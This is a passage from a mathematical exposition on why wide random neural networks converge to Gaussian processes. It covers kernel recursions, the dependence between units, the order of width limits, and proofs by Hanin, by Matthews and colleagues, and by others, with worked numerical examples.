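The induction also gives the kernel of each layer from the kernel of the layer below:

$$K^{(\ell+1)}(x,x')=C_b+C_W\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(u)\phi(v)],$$

where $u$ and $v$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances $K^{(\ell)}(x,x)$ and $K^{(\ell)}(x',x')$, and covariance $K^{(\ell)}(x,x')$. With Gaussian parameters the recursion starts from $K^{(1)}(x,x')=C_b+C_W\,x\cdot x'/n_0$. Setting $x=x'$ recovers the variance recursion used earlier to check that variances stay finite.

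In the standard example every variance is 1, so only the correlation changes from layer to layer. The arc-cosine formula maps a correlation of $\cos t$ in one layer to $\frac1\pi(\sin t+(\pi-t)\cos t)$ in the next. For two orthogonal inputs, it gives a correlation of 0.318 after one hidden layer and, applied again, 0.494 after two.

| Hidden layers | Output correlation, orthogonal inputs | Output correlation, opposite inputs |
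|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.318 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.494 |
| 4 | 0.681 | 0.605 |
| 10 | 0.872 | 0.855 |

One hidden layer takes the correlation between opposite inputs from $-1$ to 0, so they lag one layer behind orthogonal inputs. All correlations approach 1 with depth, so a very deep network of this kind gives nearly the same output at any two inputs of equal length. Lee and colleagues found that Gaussian-process predictions degrade towards chance at great depth, when differences between kernel values become too small to resolve at the available numerical precision.

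When the expectation has no closed formula for an activation function, it must be computed numerically as a two-dimensional integral. Doing this separately for every pair of inputs takes nearly $10^{15}$ evaluations per layer with 50,000 training images, 10,000 test images and a grid of 501 points per variable. Lee and colleagues instead rescale all inputs to the same length and tabulate the integral once over a grid of variances and correlations, which takes about $6\times10^{10}$ evaluations. They then get each value by interpolating in the table.

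Cho and Saul obtained the recursion in 2009, before the argument for it existed, by applying their feature map to its own output. Matthews and colleagues call that reasoning erroneous, because the output can have infinitely many coordinates while the map expects an ordinary input vector. They also note that several papers on signal propagation in random networks reach equivalent equations by a second-order approximation. Showing that a wide network actually follows the recursion requires a separate proof.

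### Uncorrelated but dependent

In the standard example, let $S=\frac1n\sum_j\phi(z^{(1)}_j)^2$, the random covariance of the second layer at a single input. Given the first hidden layer, each second-layer preactivation is Gaussian with variance $S$, and different units are independent because their weights are. But $S$ is random and shared by every unit in the layer, so when the first layer has large outputs, all second-layer preactivations tend to be large in magnitude.

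Neal's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, states that two outputs of a network with one hidden layer are independent because the weights into them are independent. Hanin points out that this is a mistake. The outputs are independent given the hidden layer, but not unconditionally. With a single hidden unit, the two outputs are $W_1\phi(z)$ and $W_2\phi(z)$. In half of all networks the unit is inactive and both outputs are zero, so if one output is zero, the other is too. Neal's theorem for a single output does not depend on this claim. In a deeper network, though, those outputs are the units of the second hidden layer, and the next step of the induction requires them to be independent.

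Ordinary correlation cannot detect the dependence, since $\mathbb{E}[z_1z_2]=0$ exactly. Rank-based measures cannot either. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021), in *Dependence between Bayesian neural network units*, prove that Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho, which compare the ordering of values instead of the values themselves, are both zero for such units. What they find instead is a pattern of signs. For two units in the same layer, from the second layer on, consider

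$$\Delta(a,b)=P(z_1\ge a,\;z_2\ge b)-P(z_1\ge a)\,P(z_2\ge b).$$

This is at least zero when $a$ and $b$ have the same sign and at most zero when their signs differ, because a larger $S$ raises the probability of exceeding a positive threshold and lowers the probability of exceeding a negative one. In simulations with $10^5$ random ReLU networks of 2 to 4 hidden layers, $\Delta$ followed this pattern and shrank as the width rose from 2 to 10. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) names this dependence as one of the main obstacles to describing the output distribution of finite-width networks.

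The dependence is easiest to see in the tails. In the standard example at width 100, a second-layer preactivation has about a 0.37% chance of exceeding 3 in absolute value. If one unit's preactivation exceeds 3 in absolute value, the chance that any other given unit's does too is about 0.75%.

### Small correlations in a large sum

Squaring the preactivations makes the dependence measurable. Given the first layer, the expected product of $z_1^2$ and $z_2^2$ is $S^2$, and each has expected value $S$. Therefore

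$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_1^2,z_2^2)=\mathbb{E}[S^2]-\mathbb{E}[S]^2=\mathrm{Var}(S)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\phi(z)^2)}{n}=\frac{6-1}{n}=\frac5n.$$

For standard normal $z$, $\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^4]=4\cdot\frac32=6$, because $\sqrt2^{\,4}=4$ and positive values contribute half of the normal fourth moment, which is 3. The variance of $z_1^2$ is $3\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]-1=2+15/n$. Dividing the covariance of $z_1^2$ and $z_2^2$, which is $5/n$, by this variance gives a correlation of $5/(2n+15)$, or 0.023 with 100 units in each layer.

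A correlation of 0.023 looks negligible, but the next layer sums over the whole layer, not over two units. Consider the mean square $\frac1n\sum_iz_i^2$ of the second layer. As in Hanin's proof, the variance of such an average splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nz_i^2\Big)=\frac1n\,\mathrm{Var}(z_1^2)+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\mathrm{Cov}(z_1^2,z_2^2).$$

If the units were independent, only the variance part would remain. At width 100 that part is 0.0215, while the covariance part is 0.0495. Each covariance is tiny, but there are 9,900 ordered pairs of different units and only 100 single units, so the covariances add up to more than twice as much as the variances.

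| Width of both layers | Correlation of two squares | Independent part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.143 | 0.350 | 0.450 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.0215 | 0.0495 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0020 | 0.0050 |

Both parts shrink like $1/n$, so the mean square still settles at 1, as it would for independent units. But the ratio of the shared part to the independent part tends to 2.5, so a calculation that assumes independence gives the wrong size for the fluctuations at every width.

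The same thing happens to the output of a network with two hidden layers. Its variance given the second layer is the average of $\phi(z_i^{(2)})^2$, and its fourth moment is three times the expected square of that average. At width 100 the fourth moment is $3\times1.05^2\approx3.31$. Treating the second-layer units as independent, but with their true individual distribution, would give 3.16, which includes only about half of the true excess over the Gaussian value of 3. The shared randomness also makes the error grow with depth.

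Covariances between inputs also fluctuate. For two orthogonal inputs, the random covariance of the second layer has mean 0.318 and, at width 100, standard deviation 0.095. With one hidden layer, the output covariance equals the kernel at every width, but this no longer holds with two. Expanding the kernel formula to second order in these fluctuations gives an output covariance of about 0.491 at width 100, compared with 0.494 from the recursion.

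### Sending the widths to infinity one at a time

The layer-by-layer limit removes the shared randomness before the next sum is taken. Suppose the network has two hidden layers, with the second width fixed at $n_2=100$ while $n_1$ grows. The 100 second-layer preactivations at $m$ inputs form one vector of length $100m$, and the multivariate central limit theorem applies to it as it did to a one-layer network with several outputs. In the limit, $S$ equals its mean, and the preactivations are Gaussian and independent across the 100 units.

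If $\phi$ is continuous, the output is a continuous function of this vector, the output weights and the bias, so its distribution also converges. The limit is the distribution of a network with a single hidden layer of 100 independent Gaussian units. Neal's argument then shows that this distribution becomes Gaussian as $n_2$ grows. Repeating these two steps proves the layer-by-layer statement for deeper networks, provided that the variances remain finite.

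For two hidden layers, the proof establishes an iterated limit. For every tolerance and every sufficiently large $n_2$, there is a threshold $N(n_2)$ such that networks with $n_1\ge N(n_2)$ are within the tolerance of the Gaussian process. The proof gives no information about how fast $N(n_2)$ grows. The layers of real networks usually have similar widths, but if $N(n_2)$ grew like $n_2^2$, networks with $n_1=n_2$ would never reach the threshold, however wide they were.

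The first step fails when the widths are equal. The central limit theorem describes a vector of fixed length, built from a growing number of terms. When $n_1=n_2=n$, the vector of second-layer preactivations grows as fast as the number of terms, and convergence of any fixed group of its entries does not control an average over all of them. Matthews and colleagues make this point about the induction lemma, which they credit to Tamir Hazan and Tommi Jaakkola. The lemma assumes an exactly normal layer, but a finite network only approaches normality, and the speed of that approach might affect the distribution in later layers.

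### Order and speed

For Gaussian weights, the order of the limits does not matter, but this does not close the gap. Suppose that $n_1$ stays at 100 in the standard example while $n_2$ goes to infinity. Given the first layer, the second-layer units are independent, so the average of $\phi(z_i^{(2)})^2$ converges to $S$. The output becomes Gaussian with random variance $S$, and its fourth moment is 3.15. Widening the second layer alone therefore does not produce a Gaussian output. Letting $n_1$ grow afterwards sends $S$ to 1, which gives the usual limit.

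Lee and colleagues give a general version in an appendix. They describe the network as a chain of random covariance matrices, each depending only on the one before it, and replace each step by its deterministic limit. The derivation does not depend on the order of the limits, but it treats each step with the matrix below held fixed, while in a real network that matrix is still changing as the widths grow.

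The order in which the widths grow is harder to settle when the weights are dependent. In the model of Lee, Ayed and colleagues, each hidden unit has a random variance shared by its outgoing weights. The limit is a mixture of Gaussians, and their theorem takes the widths to infinity in a prescribed order. They left open the problem of finding more natural ways to take the limit. Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025), in *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, give conditions on the activation function and the random variances under which every order leads to the same mixture.

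Even if sending the layer widths to infinity one at a time gave the same limit in every order, the limit could be different when the widths grow together. For example, $n_1n_2/(n_1^2+n_2^2)$ tends to 0 when either variable goes to infinity first and the other follows, but it equals $1/2$ whenever $n_1=n_2$.

An artificial network shows that speed can matter in practice as well as in principle. Keep the first hidden layer of the standard example, but give the second hidden layer the activation function

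$$\psi(u)=\frac{e^{u^2/4}}{\sqrt{1+u^2}}.$$

For $z\sim N(0,S)$, the expectation $\mathbb{E}[\psi(z)^2]$ is finite if $S\le1$ and infinite if $S>1$. At $S=1$ it is $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$. In the layer-by-layer limit, $S$ first converges to exactly 1, so the output then converges to a Gaussian with variance $\sqrt{\pi/2}$.

At finite $n_1$, however, $S$ exceeds 1 in nearly half of all networks, typically by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n_1}$. In those networks, the average of $\psi(z_i^{(2)})^2$ grows with $n_2$ roughly like $n_2^{S-1}$, up to logarithmic factors. If $n_2=n_1$, then $n_2^{S-1}$ tends to 1 and the output becomes Gaussian. If $n_2$ grows like $e^{n_1}$, then $n_2^{S-1}$ grows like the exponential of a multiple of $\sqrt{n_1}$, and the output diverges in about half of the networks. The layer-by-layer limit is therefore Gaussian, but there is no joint limit that holds for all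 relative rates of growth.

The function $\psi$ grows far too fast to satisfy the conditions on activation functions discussed earlier. Under such conditions, Matthews and colleagues, and later Hanin, proved that the dependence between units does not prevent a Gaussian limit when all widths grow together. Hanin also considers the layer-by-layer limit somewhat unnatural, and unsuited to studying finite-width corrections, because it discards the shared randomness that causes much of the correction.

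## A full proof by conditioning on the previous layer

Hanin proved in 2021 that the Gaussian limit also holds when all the hidden layers widen together, a case the layer-by-layer argument does not cover. His theorem fixes the depth and the numbers of inputs and outputs, and lets the hidden widths $n_1,\dots,n_L$ go to infinity at any relative rates. The weights, biases and activation function must satisfy his conditions from the section on finite variances. Hanin credits Lee and colleagues with the starting idea that the units in one layer are independent once we know the outputs of the previous layer.

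Most of the work lies in the case of Gaussian weights. A separate replacement argument then extends the result to other distributions.

### The random covariance

Suppose that all weights above the first layer are Gaussian. The first-layer weights can have any distribution with mean zero and finite moments. Draw all the parameters up to layer $\ell$ and hold them fixed. A preactivation in layer $\ell+1$ is then a Gaussian bias plus a sum of independent Gaussian weights, each times a fixed number $\phi(z_j)$. Such a sum is exactly Gaussian at every width, so this step needs no central limit theorem. The covariance of its values at inputs $x$ and $x'$ is

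$$S^{(\ell+1)}(x,x')=C_b+\frac{C_W}{n_\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{n_\ell}\phi\big(z^{(\ell)}_j(x)\big)\,\phi\big(z^{(\ell)}_j(x')\big).$$

The random covariance, which the previous section computed at a single input, is an $m\times m$ matrix $S$ for a list of $m$ inputs. Given layer $\ell$, the units in layer $\ell+1$ are again independent and share the same $S$. The vector of unit $i$'s preactivations at the $m$ inputs therefore has the same distribution as $S^{1/2}G_i$, where the $G_i$ are standard Gaussian vectors independent of one another and of $S$.

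In the standard example with one hidden layer of width 100, $S$ has a standard deviation of 0.22 across networks. If we keep one network's hidden layer and redraw only the output weights, the standard deviation of the output is therefore typically between 0.88 and 1.11. At width 10,000, $S$ has a standard deviation of 0.022.

In a deep network, the Gaussian shape comes from the last layer of weights, and the hard part of the proof is using a law of large numbers to show that $S$ converges to a constant. Two earlier examples each have only one of these properties. In the sparse network with three connections per output, $S$ converges to 1, but the output is not Gaussian because its last weights are not. The scaled sum of the terms $G\varepsilon_i$ becomes Gaussian given $G$, but its variance $G^2$ stays random.

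Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, trace the non-Gaussian behaviour of finite networks with Gaussian weights to the fluctuations of $S$, which are of order $n^{-1/2}$. Every fourth cumulant of the preactivations is a sum of covariances between entries of $S$. The fourth cumulant of one unit at one input is $3\,\mathrm{Var}(S)$.

### Averages over a layer

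Apart from the constants $C_b$ and $C_W$, each entry of $S$ is an average over the units of a layer, with the same function applied to each unit. Hanin calls such averages collective observables and proves a law of large numbers for all of them at once. Write $z_j^{(\ell)}$ for the vector of unit $j$'s preactivations at the $m$ inputs. For a continuous function $f$ that grows no faster than a polynomial, let

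$$A_\ell(f)=\frac1{n_\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{n_\ell}f\big(z^{(\ell)}_j\big).$$

The claim is that, as the widths grow, the mean of $A_\ell(f)$ converges to a finite number and its variance tends to zero. Chebyshev's inequality then implies that $A_\ell(f)$ converges in probability to that number. Hanin states the result for measurable $f$, but he uses continuity when he takes the limit. This is enough for the theorem, which needs the result only for continuous functions.

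The proof is by induction on the layer. It has to cover all such functions $f$ together, because proving the claim for one function in a layer uses the claim for other functions in the layer below.

In the first layer, the units are independent and their distribution does not depend on the width. The mean of $A_1(f)$ is therefore $\mathbb{E}f(z^{(1)}_1)$ at every width, and the variance is $\mathrm{Var}(f(z^{(1)}_1))/n_1$, which tends to zero.

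Now suppose that the claim holds in layer $\ell$. Since $\phi$ grows no faster than a power, the claim applies to the products $\phi(z)\phi(z')$, so $S^{(\ell+1)}$ converges in probability to a constant matrix $K^{(\ell+1)}$. For a covariance matrix $S$, define

$$h(S)=\mathbb{E}\,f(S^{1/2}G),$$

the expected value of $f$ at a Gaussian vector with covariance $S$. Given layer $\ell$, the expected value of $f(z_i^{(\ell+1)})$ is $h(S^{(\ell+1)})$ for every unit $i$.

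**The mean.** All units in a layer have the same distribution, so the mean of $A_{\ell+1}(f)$ is $\mathbb{E}\,h(S^{(\ell+1)})$. The function $h$ is continuous, which gives $h(S^{(\ell+1)})\to h(K^{(\ell+1)})$ in probability. That is not enough for the expectations to converge, as Nobel's variable that equals $n$ with probability $1/n$ shows. The moments of $S^{(\ell+1)}$ must also stay bounded as the widths grow. By Jensen's inequality, for any $p\ge1$,

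$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac1{n_\ell}\sum_j\phi(z_j^{(\ell)})^2\Big)^{p}\Big]\le\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1{n_\ell}\sum_j|\phi(z_j^{(\ell)})|^{2p}\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the mean of another average over layer $\ell$. It converges by assumption, so it is bounded. Since $h(S)$ grows no faster than a polynomial in the entries of $S$, these moment bounds give $\mathbb{E}\,h(S^{(\ell+1)})\to h(K^{(\ell+1)})$.

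**The variance.** The variance splits into the same two parts as the mean square in the previous section:

$$\mathrm{Var}\,A_{\ell+1}(f)=\frac1{n_{\ell+1}}\mathrm{Var}\,f(z_1)+\Big(1-\frac1{n_{\ell+1}}\Big)\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(z_1),f(z_2)\big),$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ belong to two units of layer $\ell+1$. The variance of $f(z_1)$ is at most $\mathbb{E}f(z_1)^2$. This is the mean of $A_{\ell+1}(f^2)$, which the previous step showed to be bounded, so the $1/n_{\ell+1}$ part vanishes.

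For the covariance, condition on layer $\ell$ again. The two units are then independent, and both have conditional mean $h(S^{(\ell+1)})$. By the law of total covariance,

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(z_1),f(z_2)\big)=\mathrm{Var}\big(h(S^{(\ell+1)})\big).$$

Hanin uses only an inequality here, which bounds the covariance by the variance of the conditional expectation. This variance tends to zero because $h(S^{(\ell+1)})$ converges in probability to a constant and its moments stay bounded, which completes the induction.

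When $f$ is the product $\phi(z)\phi(z')$, the limit $h(K^{(\ell+1)})$ is the Gaussian expectation in the kernel recursion, and $K^{(\ell+2)}=C_b+C_W\,h(K^{(\ell+1)})$. If the first-layer weights are not Gaussian, the recursion begins one layer later, because $K^{(2)}$ then depends on the actual distribution of the first-layer preactivations.

### The induction in the standard example

At a single input of the standard example, the relevant function is $f=\phi^2$, and $h(S)=S$. With two hidden layers of width 100, the variance of $S^{(3)}$ is 0.1025, of which 0.053 is the $1/n$ part and 0.0495 comes from the covariance between units. For unequal widths,

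$$\mathrm{Var}\,S^{(3)}=\frac5{n_1}+\frac5{n_2}+\frac{25}{n_1n_2}.$$

This tends to zero whenever both widths go to infinity, however unequal they are.

The general induction also works for a joint limit, for the same reason. The new layer adds a term of order $1/n_{\ell+1}$ to a variance that depends only on the layers below, and no step depends on the relative sizes of the widths.

The induction also uses the growth condition on $\phi$. For the function $\psi$ from the previous section, $h$ is not continuous at the limiting value $S=1$, so the induction fails. A polynomial bound on $\phi$ rules out this discontinuity.

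### Finishing with the characteristic function

It remains to turn the convergence of $S$ into convergence of the output. Take a fixed number $r$ of output units and a vector $t_i$ of $m$ real numbers for each of them. Given the last hidden layer, the outputs are independent Gaussian vectors with covariance $S^{(L+1)}$, so their joint characteristic function is

$$\mathbb{E}\exp\Big(\mathrm i\sum_{i=1}^r t_i\cdot z_i^{(L+1)}\Big)=\mathbb{E}\exp\Big(-\frac12\sum_{i=1}^r t_i^{\top}S^{(L+1)}t_i\Big).$$

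The exponential on the right is a continuous function of $S^{(L+1)}$ and lies between 0 and 1. As $S^{(L+1)}$ converges in probability to $K^{(L+1)}$, the expectation converges to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac12\sum_{i=1}^r t_i^{\top}K^{(L+1)}t_i\Big).$$

This is the characteristic function of $r$ independent Gaussian vectors, each with covariance $K^{(L+1)}$. By Lévy's continuity theorem, convergence of characteristic functions at every point implies convergence in distribution. This proves the theorem for Gaussian weights at any finite set of inputs and shows that the outputs become independent of one another. Hanin uses a separate argument to extend the result to whole functions on a compact set.

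In the standard example with one hidden layer and one input, the characteristic function at $t=1$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{-S/2}=\Big(\frac{1+(1+2/n)^{-1/2}}2\Big)^n.$$

It equals 0.6103 at width 100 and 0.6066 at width 10,000, and the limit is $e^{-1/2}\approx0.6065$.

The convergence of $S$ is necessary as well as sufficient for a Gaussian limit. If a unit's preactivation at one input becomes normal with variance $K$ in the limit, then $\mathbb{E}\,e^{-t^2S/2}\to e^{-t^2K/2}$ for every $t$. This means the Laplace transform of $S$ converges to the Laplace transform of the constant $K$, so $S$ must converge to $K$.

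### Replacing non-Gaussian weights

If the weights above the first layer are not Gaussian, a preactivation is not exactly Gaussian given the layer below, so the proof needs a central limit theorem. Hanin uses Lindeberg's method of replacing the weights by Gaussian ones with the same mean and variance.

With the layer below held fixed, a preactivation is a sum of independent terms $X_j=W_j\phi(z_j)$. Let $Y_j$ be independent Gaussian variables with the same means and variances as the $X_j$. To prove that the two sums have the same limit in distribution, it is enough to show that the difference between the expected values of $g(\sum_j X_j)$ and $g(\sum_j Y_j)$ tends to zero for every smooth function $g$ that vanishes outside a bounded region.

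Replace the terms one at a time. At step $j$, let $R$ be the sum of all the other terms, some of them already Gaussian. Taylor's theorem gives

$$g(R+X_j)=g(R)+g'(R)X_j+\tfrac12g''(R)X_j^2+\text{remainder},$$

where the remainder is at most $\frac16\sup|g'''|\,|X_j|^3$ in absolute value. Since $R$ is independent of both $X_j$ and $Y_j$, the linear terms have expected value zero, and the quadratic terms have the same expected value for $X_j$ as for $Y_j$. One replacement therefore changes $\mathbb{E}\,g$ by at most

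$$\tfrac16\sup|g'''|\,\big(\mathbb{E}|X_j|^3+\mathbb{E}|Y_j|^3\big).$$

A weight has size of order $n^{-1/2}$, so this is of order $n^{-3/2}$, and the $n$ replacements together cost at most order $n^{-1/2}$.

Let the output weights in the standard example with one hidden layer be $\pm1/\sqrt n$ with equal probability, and take $g(u)=\cos u$, whose derivatives never exceed 1 in absolute value. The error bound needs only a bounded third derivative, so it applies even though $g$ does not vanish outside a bounded region. At width 100, the expected value of $g$ is 0.6073 for the two-valued weights and 0.6103 for Gaussian ones. The gap is 0.003, while the third-order bound is 0.098. Both kinds of weight are symmetric, so their third moments are zero, and expanding one order further lowers the bound to 0.01 and makes it shrink like $1/n$.

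### The cost of tracking many units

For several units in the next layer the replacement costs more. Hanin replaces all the weights leaving a given hidden unit in one step, which moves the preactivations of every unit above it. If we track $r$ units, the third-order term of the Taylor expansion contains $r^3$ combinations of them, and the total error is at most

$$C\,r^3\,n^{-1/2}\;\mathbb{E}[A(f)],$$

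where $n$ is the width of the layer below, $A(f)$ is an average over that layer for some polynomially bounded $f$, and $C$ does not depend on the widths. For the outputs this is harmless, because their number is fixed.

In the middle of the network, the next layer has $n_{\ell+1}$ units, all of which influence the output. Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026) point out in *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* that using the same method to replace the weights into that layer gives an error bound of order $n_{\ell+1}^3/\sqrt{n_\ell}$. This bound tends to zero only if $n_\ell$ is much larger than $n_{\ell+1}^6$. If the upper layer has 100 units, the lower one would need far more than $10^{12}$ units.

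Balasubramanian and Ross reduce the factor $r^3$ to $r$ by isolating the effect of a single weight. Each weight enters only one unit of the next layer, so combinations of different units never arise. Applied to a whole layer, this more careful counting would still require $n_\ell$ to be much larger than $n_{\ell+1}^2$, which rules out layers of equal width.

### How Hanin's induction avoids the cost

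Hanin proves by induction that any fixed number of units in a layer have the same limiting distribution as in the network with Gaussian weights, without ever replacing the weights into a whole hidden layer. The claim is true in the first layer because the two networks have the same first-layer weights and biases.

Suppose the result holds in layer $\ell$, and choose $r$ units in layer $\ell+1$. Replacing only the weights into those units introduces an error of at most $Cr^3n_\ell^{-1/2}$ times the mean of an average over layer $\ell$. That mean depends on the distribution of a single unit and stays bounded, so the error vanishes as $n_\ell \to \infty$.

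The $r$ units are now exactly Gaussian given layer $\ell$, with a random covariance $S^{(\ell+1)}$ computed from the outputs of the original, non-Gaussian network. By the same split as before, the mean of $S^{(\ell+1)}$ depends on the distribution of one unit of layer $\ell$, and its variance on the joint distribution of two. By the induction hypothesis, two units of layer $\ell$ behave in the limit like two independent Gaussian units, so the covariance part of the variance tends to zero. Hence $S^{(\ell+1)}$ converges to the same constant matrix $K^{(\ell+1)}$ as in the Gaussian network, and the characteristic function of the $r$ units converges to that of their Gaussian limit.

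Here, convergence of a fixed group of units controls the average over a whole layer because every pair of units in the layer has the same joint distribution and the moments stay bounded, so one pair determines the variance of the average. Such convergence does not control the average in general, as noted in the discussion of the layer-by-layer limit.

Hanin gets the convergence of the means from the induction hypothesis, but the functions being averaged are unbounded, so this step also needs moment bounds that do not depend on the width. Balasubramanian and Ross obtain these bounds by expanding the $2p$-th power of $\sum_jW_j\phi(z_j)$ into $n^{2p}$ products and counting those with nonzero expectation. Because the weights are independent with mean zero, a product has expected value zero unless every weight in it occurs at least twice. This leaves at most a constant times $n^p$ products (29,800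 of $10^8$ for the fourth moment at width 100), each with expected value of order $n^{-p}$, so the moment stays bounded.

Their proof makes the whole induction quantitative for Lipschitz activation functions. The error in a layer depends on three quantities from the layer below: how far the mean of $\phi(z)\phi(z')$ is from its limit, the variance of this product divided by the width, and the covariance between two units. They bound the covariance and the error in the mean using the distance of one or two units from their Gaussian limits, so the induction never involves more than two units of a hidden layer at once.

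Several other proofs handle the non-Gaussian sum differently. Bassetti and De Palma condition on the layer below and apply a central limit theorem directly. The sum in Lyapunov's condition is then random, but for some $p>2$ its expected value is of order $n^{1-p/2}$, which tends to zero. A law of large numbers again shows that the conditional variance converges to a constant. Celli uses Stein's method, which measures the distance from a Gaussian through an equation that only the Gaussian satisfies. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) treats general computations built from random matrices and functions applied coordinate by coordinate. It allows non-Gaussian matrix entries if their $k$-th moments are at most a constant times $n^{-k/2}$, but then requires smoother functions than in the Gaussian case.

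### Averaging over the Gaussian layers above

The factor $n_{\ell+1}^3$ comes from treating the rest of the network as an arbitrary function of $n_{\ell+1}$ variables. Giovagnini and colleagues remove it by using that function's specific form. They replace the weights with Gaussian ones a whole layer at a time, starting from the output, so that every layer above the current one already has Gaussian weights.

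Take a network with no biases and a single input. Let $F$ be a smooth test function of the output, and fix the preactivations $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ of the last hidden layer. Averaging $F$ over the Gaussian output weights gives

$$\mathcal F(x)=\mathbb{E}\,F\big(\sqrt{q(x)}\,Z\big),\qquad q(x)=\frac{C_W}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(x_i)^2,$$

where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian vector. The function $\mathcal F$ has $n$ variables but depends on them only through the single number $q(x)$, which is the random covariance. Each unit contributes only a term of order $1/n$ to it, so moving one $x_i$ has little effect on $\mathcal F$.

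The replacement error depends on the sum of the third derivatives of $\mathcal F$ over all triples of units. Every derivative of $q$ with respect to a single $x_i$ is of order $1/n$, and every mixed derivative of $q$ is zero. The chain rule then gives the following sizes.

| Units in the triple | Number of triples | Third derivative of $\mathcal F$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All different | about $n^3$ | order $n^{-3}$ | bounded |
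| Two the same | about $3n^2$ | order $n^{-2}$ | bounded |
| All the same | $n$ | order $n^{-1}$ | bounded |

Here the total of the $n^3$ derivatives stays bounded as $n$ grows, whereas for an arbitrary function of $n$ variables each of them could be of order 1. Replacing the weights into the last hidden layer therefore introduces an error of only order $1/\sqrt{n_{L-1}}$, with no factor for the number of units that receive them.

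The same reasoning applies to the lower layers, because the result of averaging over two Gaussian layers again depends on the layer below them only through its average $q$. When the errors from all layers are added, the expected value of $F$ differs between the original network and the Gaussian one by at most a constant times $\sum_{k=1}^L n_k^{-1/2}$. The widths can therefore grow at any relative rates. Giovagnini and colleagues assume Gaussian first-layer weights and use an existing theorem for the remaining distance between the Gaussian network and its limit.

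The price is smoothness, because differentiating with respect to the variance of a Gaussian uses up two derivatives of the function inside the expectation:

$$\frac{d}{dq}\,\mathbb{E}\,F(\sqrt q\,Z)=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\Delta F(\sqrt q\,Z),$$

where $\Delta F$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $F$ in each coordinate. Bounding three derivatives at one layer therefore requires six at the layer above, then twelve, and so on. With $L$ hidden layers, $\phi$ and $F$ need $3\cdot2^{L-1}$ bounded derivatives, which is 12 for three hidden layers and 1,536 for ten. The functions $\tanh$ and the sigmoid have bounded derivatives of every order. ReLU is unbounded and has a kink, so the theorem does not cover the standard example. On the other hand, the weights above the first layer need only a finite third moment, while Hanin assumes moments of every order.

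Gaussian biases of fixed positive variance reduce the requirement to three bounded derivatives at any depth. Without biases, the variance of a preactivation given the layer below can be arbitrarily close to zero, where $\phi(\sqrt s\,u)^2$ can have unbounded derivatives with respect to $s$. A bias of variance $C_b$ changes this expression to $\phi(\sqrt{s+C_b}\,u)^2$, whose first three derivatives in $s$ are bounded for each $u$ by a polynomial in $|u|$. Bounds on three derivatives at one layer give the same number at the next, so the number required no longer doubles. The biases also smooth the output, so $F$ must be bounded but need not be continuous.

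## A proof by exchangeability, and what each proof assumes

With Gaussian weights, the proof in the previous section needs no central limit theorem, because a preactivation is exactly Gaussian given the layer below. Three years earlier, Matthews and colleagues had proved the joint limit using the original form of the argument, which treats a preactivation as a sum of many terms. The terms in a deep network are not independent, so they relied on exchangeability, a weaker property that the terms do have. They assumed Gaussian weights and biases and a continuous activation function that satisfies the linear bound.

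### Writing a preactivation as a sum of exchangeable terms

The proof first reduces the problem to one dimension by the Cramér–Wold method. Choose finitely many pairs of an input $x$ and a unit $i$ in layer $\ell+1$, give each pair a coefficient $a_{x,i}$, and leave out the biases. The resulting combination of preactivations is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_\ell}}\sum_{j=1}^{n_\ell}X_j,\qquad X_j=\sqrt{C_W}\sum_{(x,i)}a_{x,i}\,\widehat W_{ij}\,\phi\big(z_j^{(\ell)}(x)\big),$$

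where the $\widehat W_{ij}$ are independent standard normal variables. The pairs may involve several units, so a normal limit for every combination also makes different units independent in the limit, as the next layer's argument requires.

The terms $X_j$ are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when we reorder them. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite sequence is exchangeable if and only if its terms are independent and identically distributed given some further random quantity. Here that quantity is the list of outputs of layer $\ell-1$. Given these outputs, the units of layer $\ell$ are independent and identically distributed, and each $X_j$ uses its own independently drawn weights. For $\ell=1$ there is nothing random to condition on, so the terms are independent.

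De Finetti's theorem needs an infinite sequence, but a layer has finitely many units. Matthews and colleagues therefore imagine infinitely many units in every layer, each of which still sums over only the first $n_\ell$ units below. The extra units feed into nothing, so the output is unchanged. The extension matters because finite exchangeable sequences can behave very differently from infinite ones. For example, $n/2$ copies of $+1$ and $n/2$ copies of $-1$ in random order are exchangeable with mean 0 and variance 1, but their sum is always zero. Any two of these terms have correlation $-1/(n-1)$, and an infinite exchangeable sequence cannot have negative correlations.

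### A central limit theorem for exchangeable terms

Blum, Chernoff and colleagues (1958), in *Central Limit Theorems for Interchangeable Processes*, proved the theorem that the argument uses. For each $n$, let $X_1,X_2,\dots$ be an infinite exchangeable sequence with mean 0, variance 1 and a finite absolute third moment. The distribution of the terms may change with $n$. Then $n^{-1/2}\sum_{j\le n}X_j$ converges to a standard normal variable if

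1. $\mathbb{E}[X_1X_2]$ tends to zero faster than $1/n$,
2. $\mathbb{E}[X_1^2X_2^2]\to1$,
3. $\mathbb{E}\lvert X_1\rvert^3$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$.

De Finetti's theorem explains the conditions. By the theorem, we can produce the sequence by first drawing a distribution at random, so that its mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ are random, and then drawing all the terms independently from it. Given $m$ and $s^2$, the scaled sum has mean $\sqrt n\,m$ and variance $s^2$.

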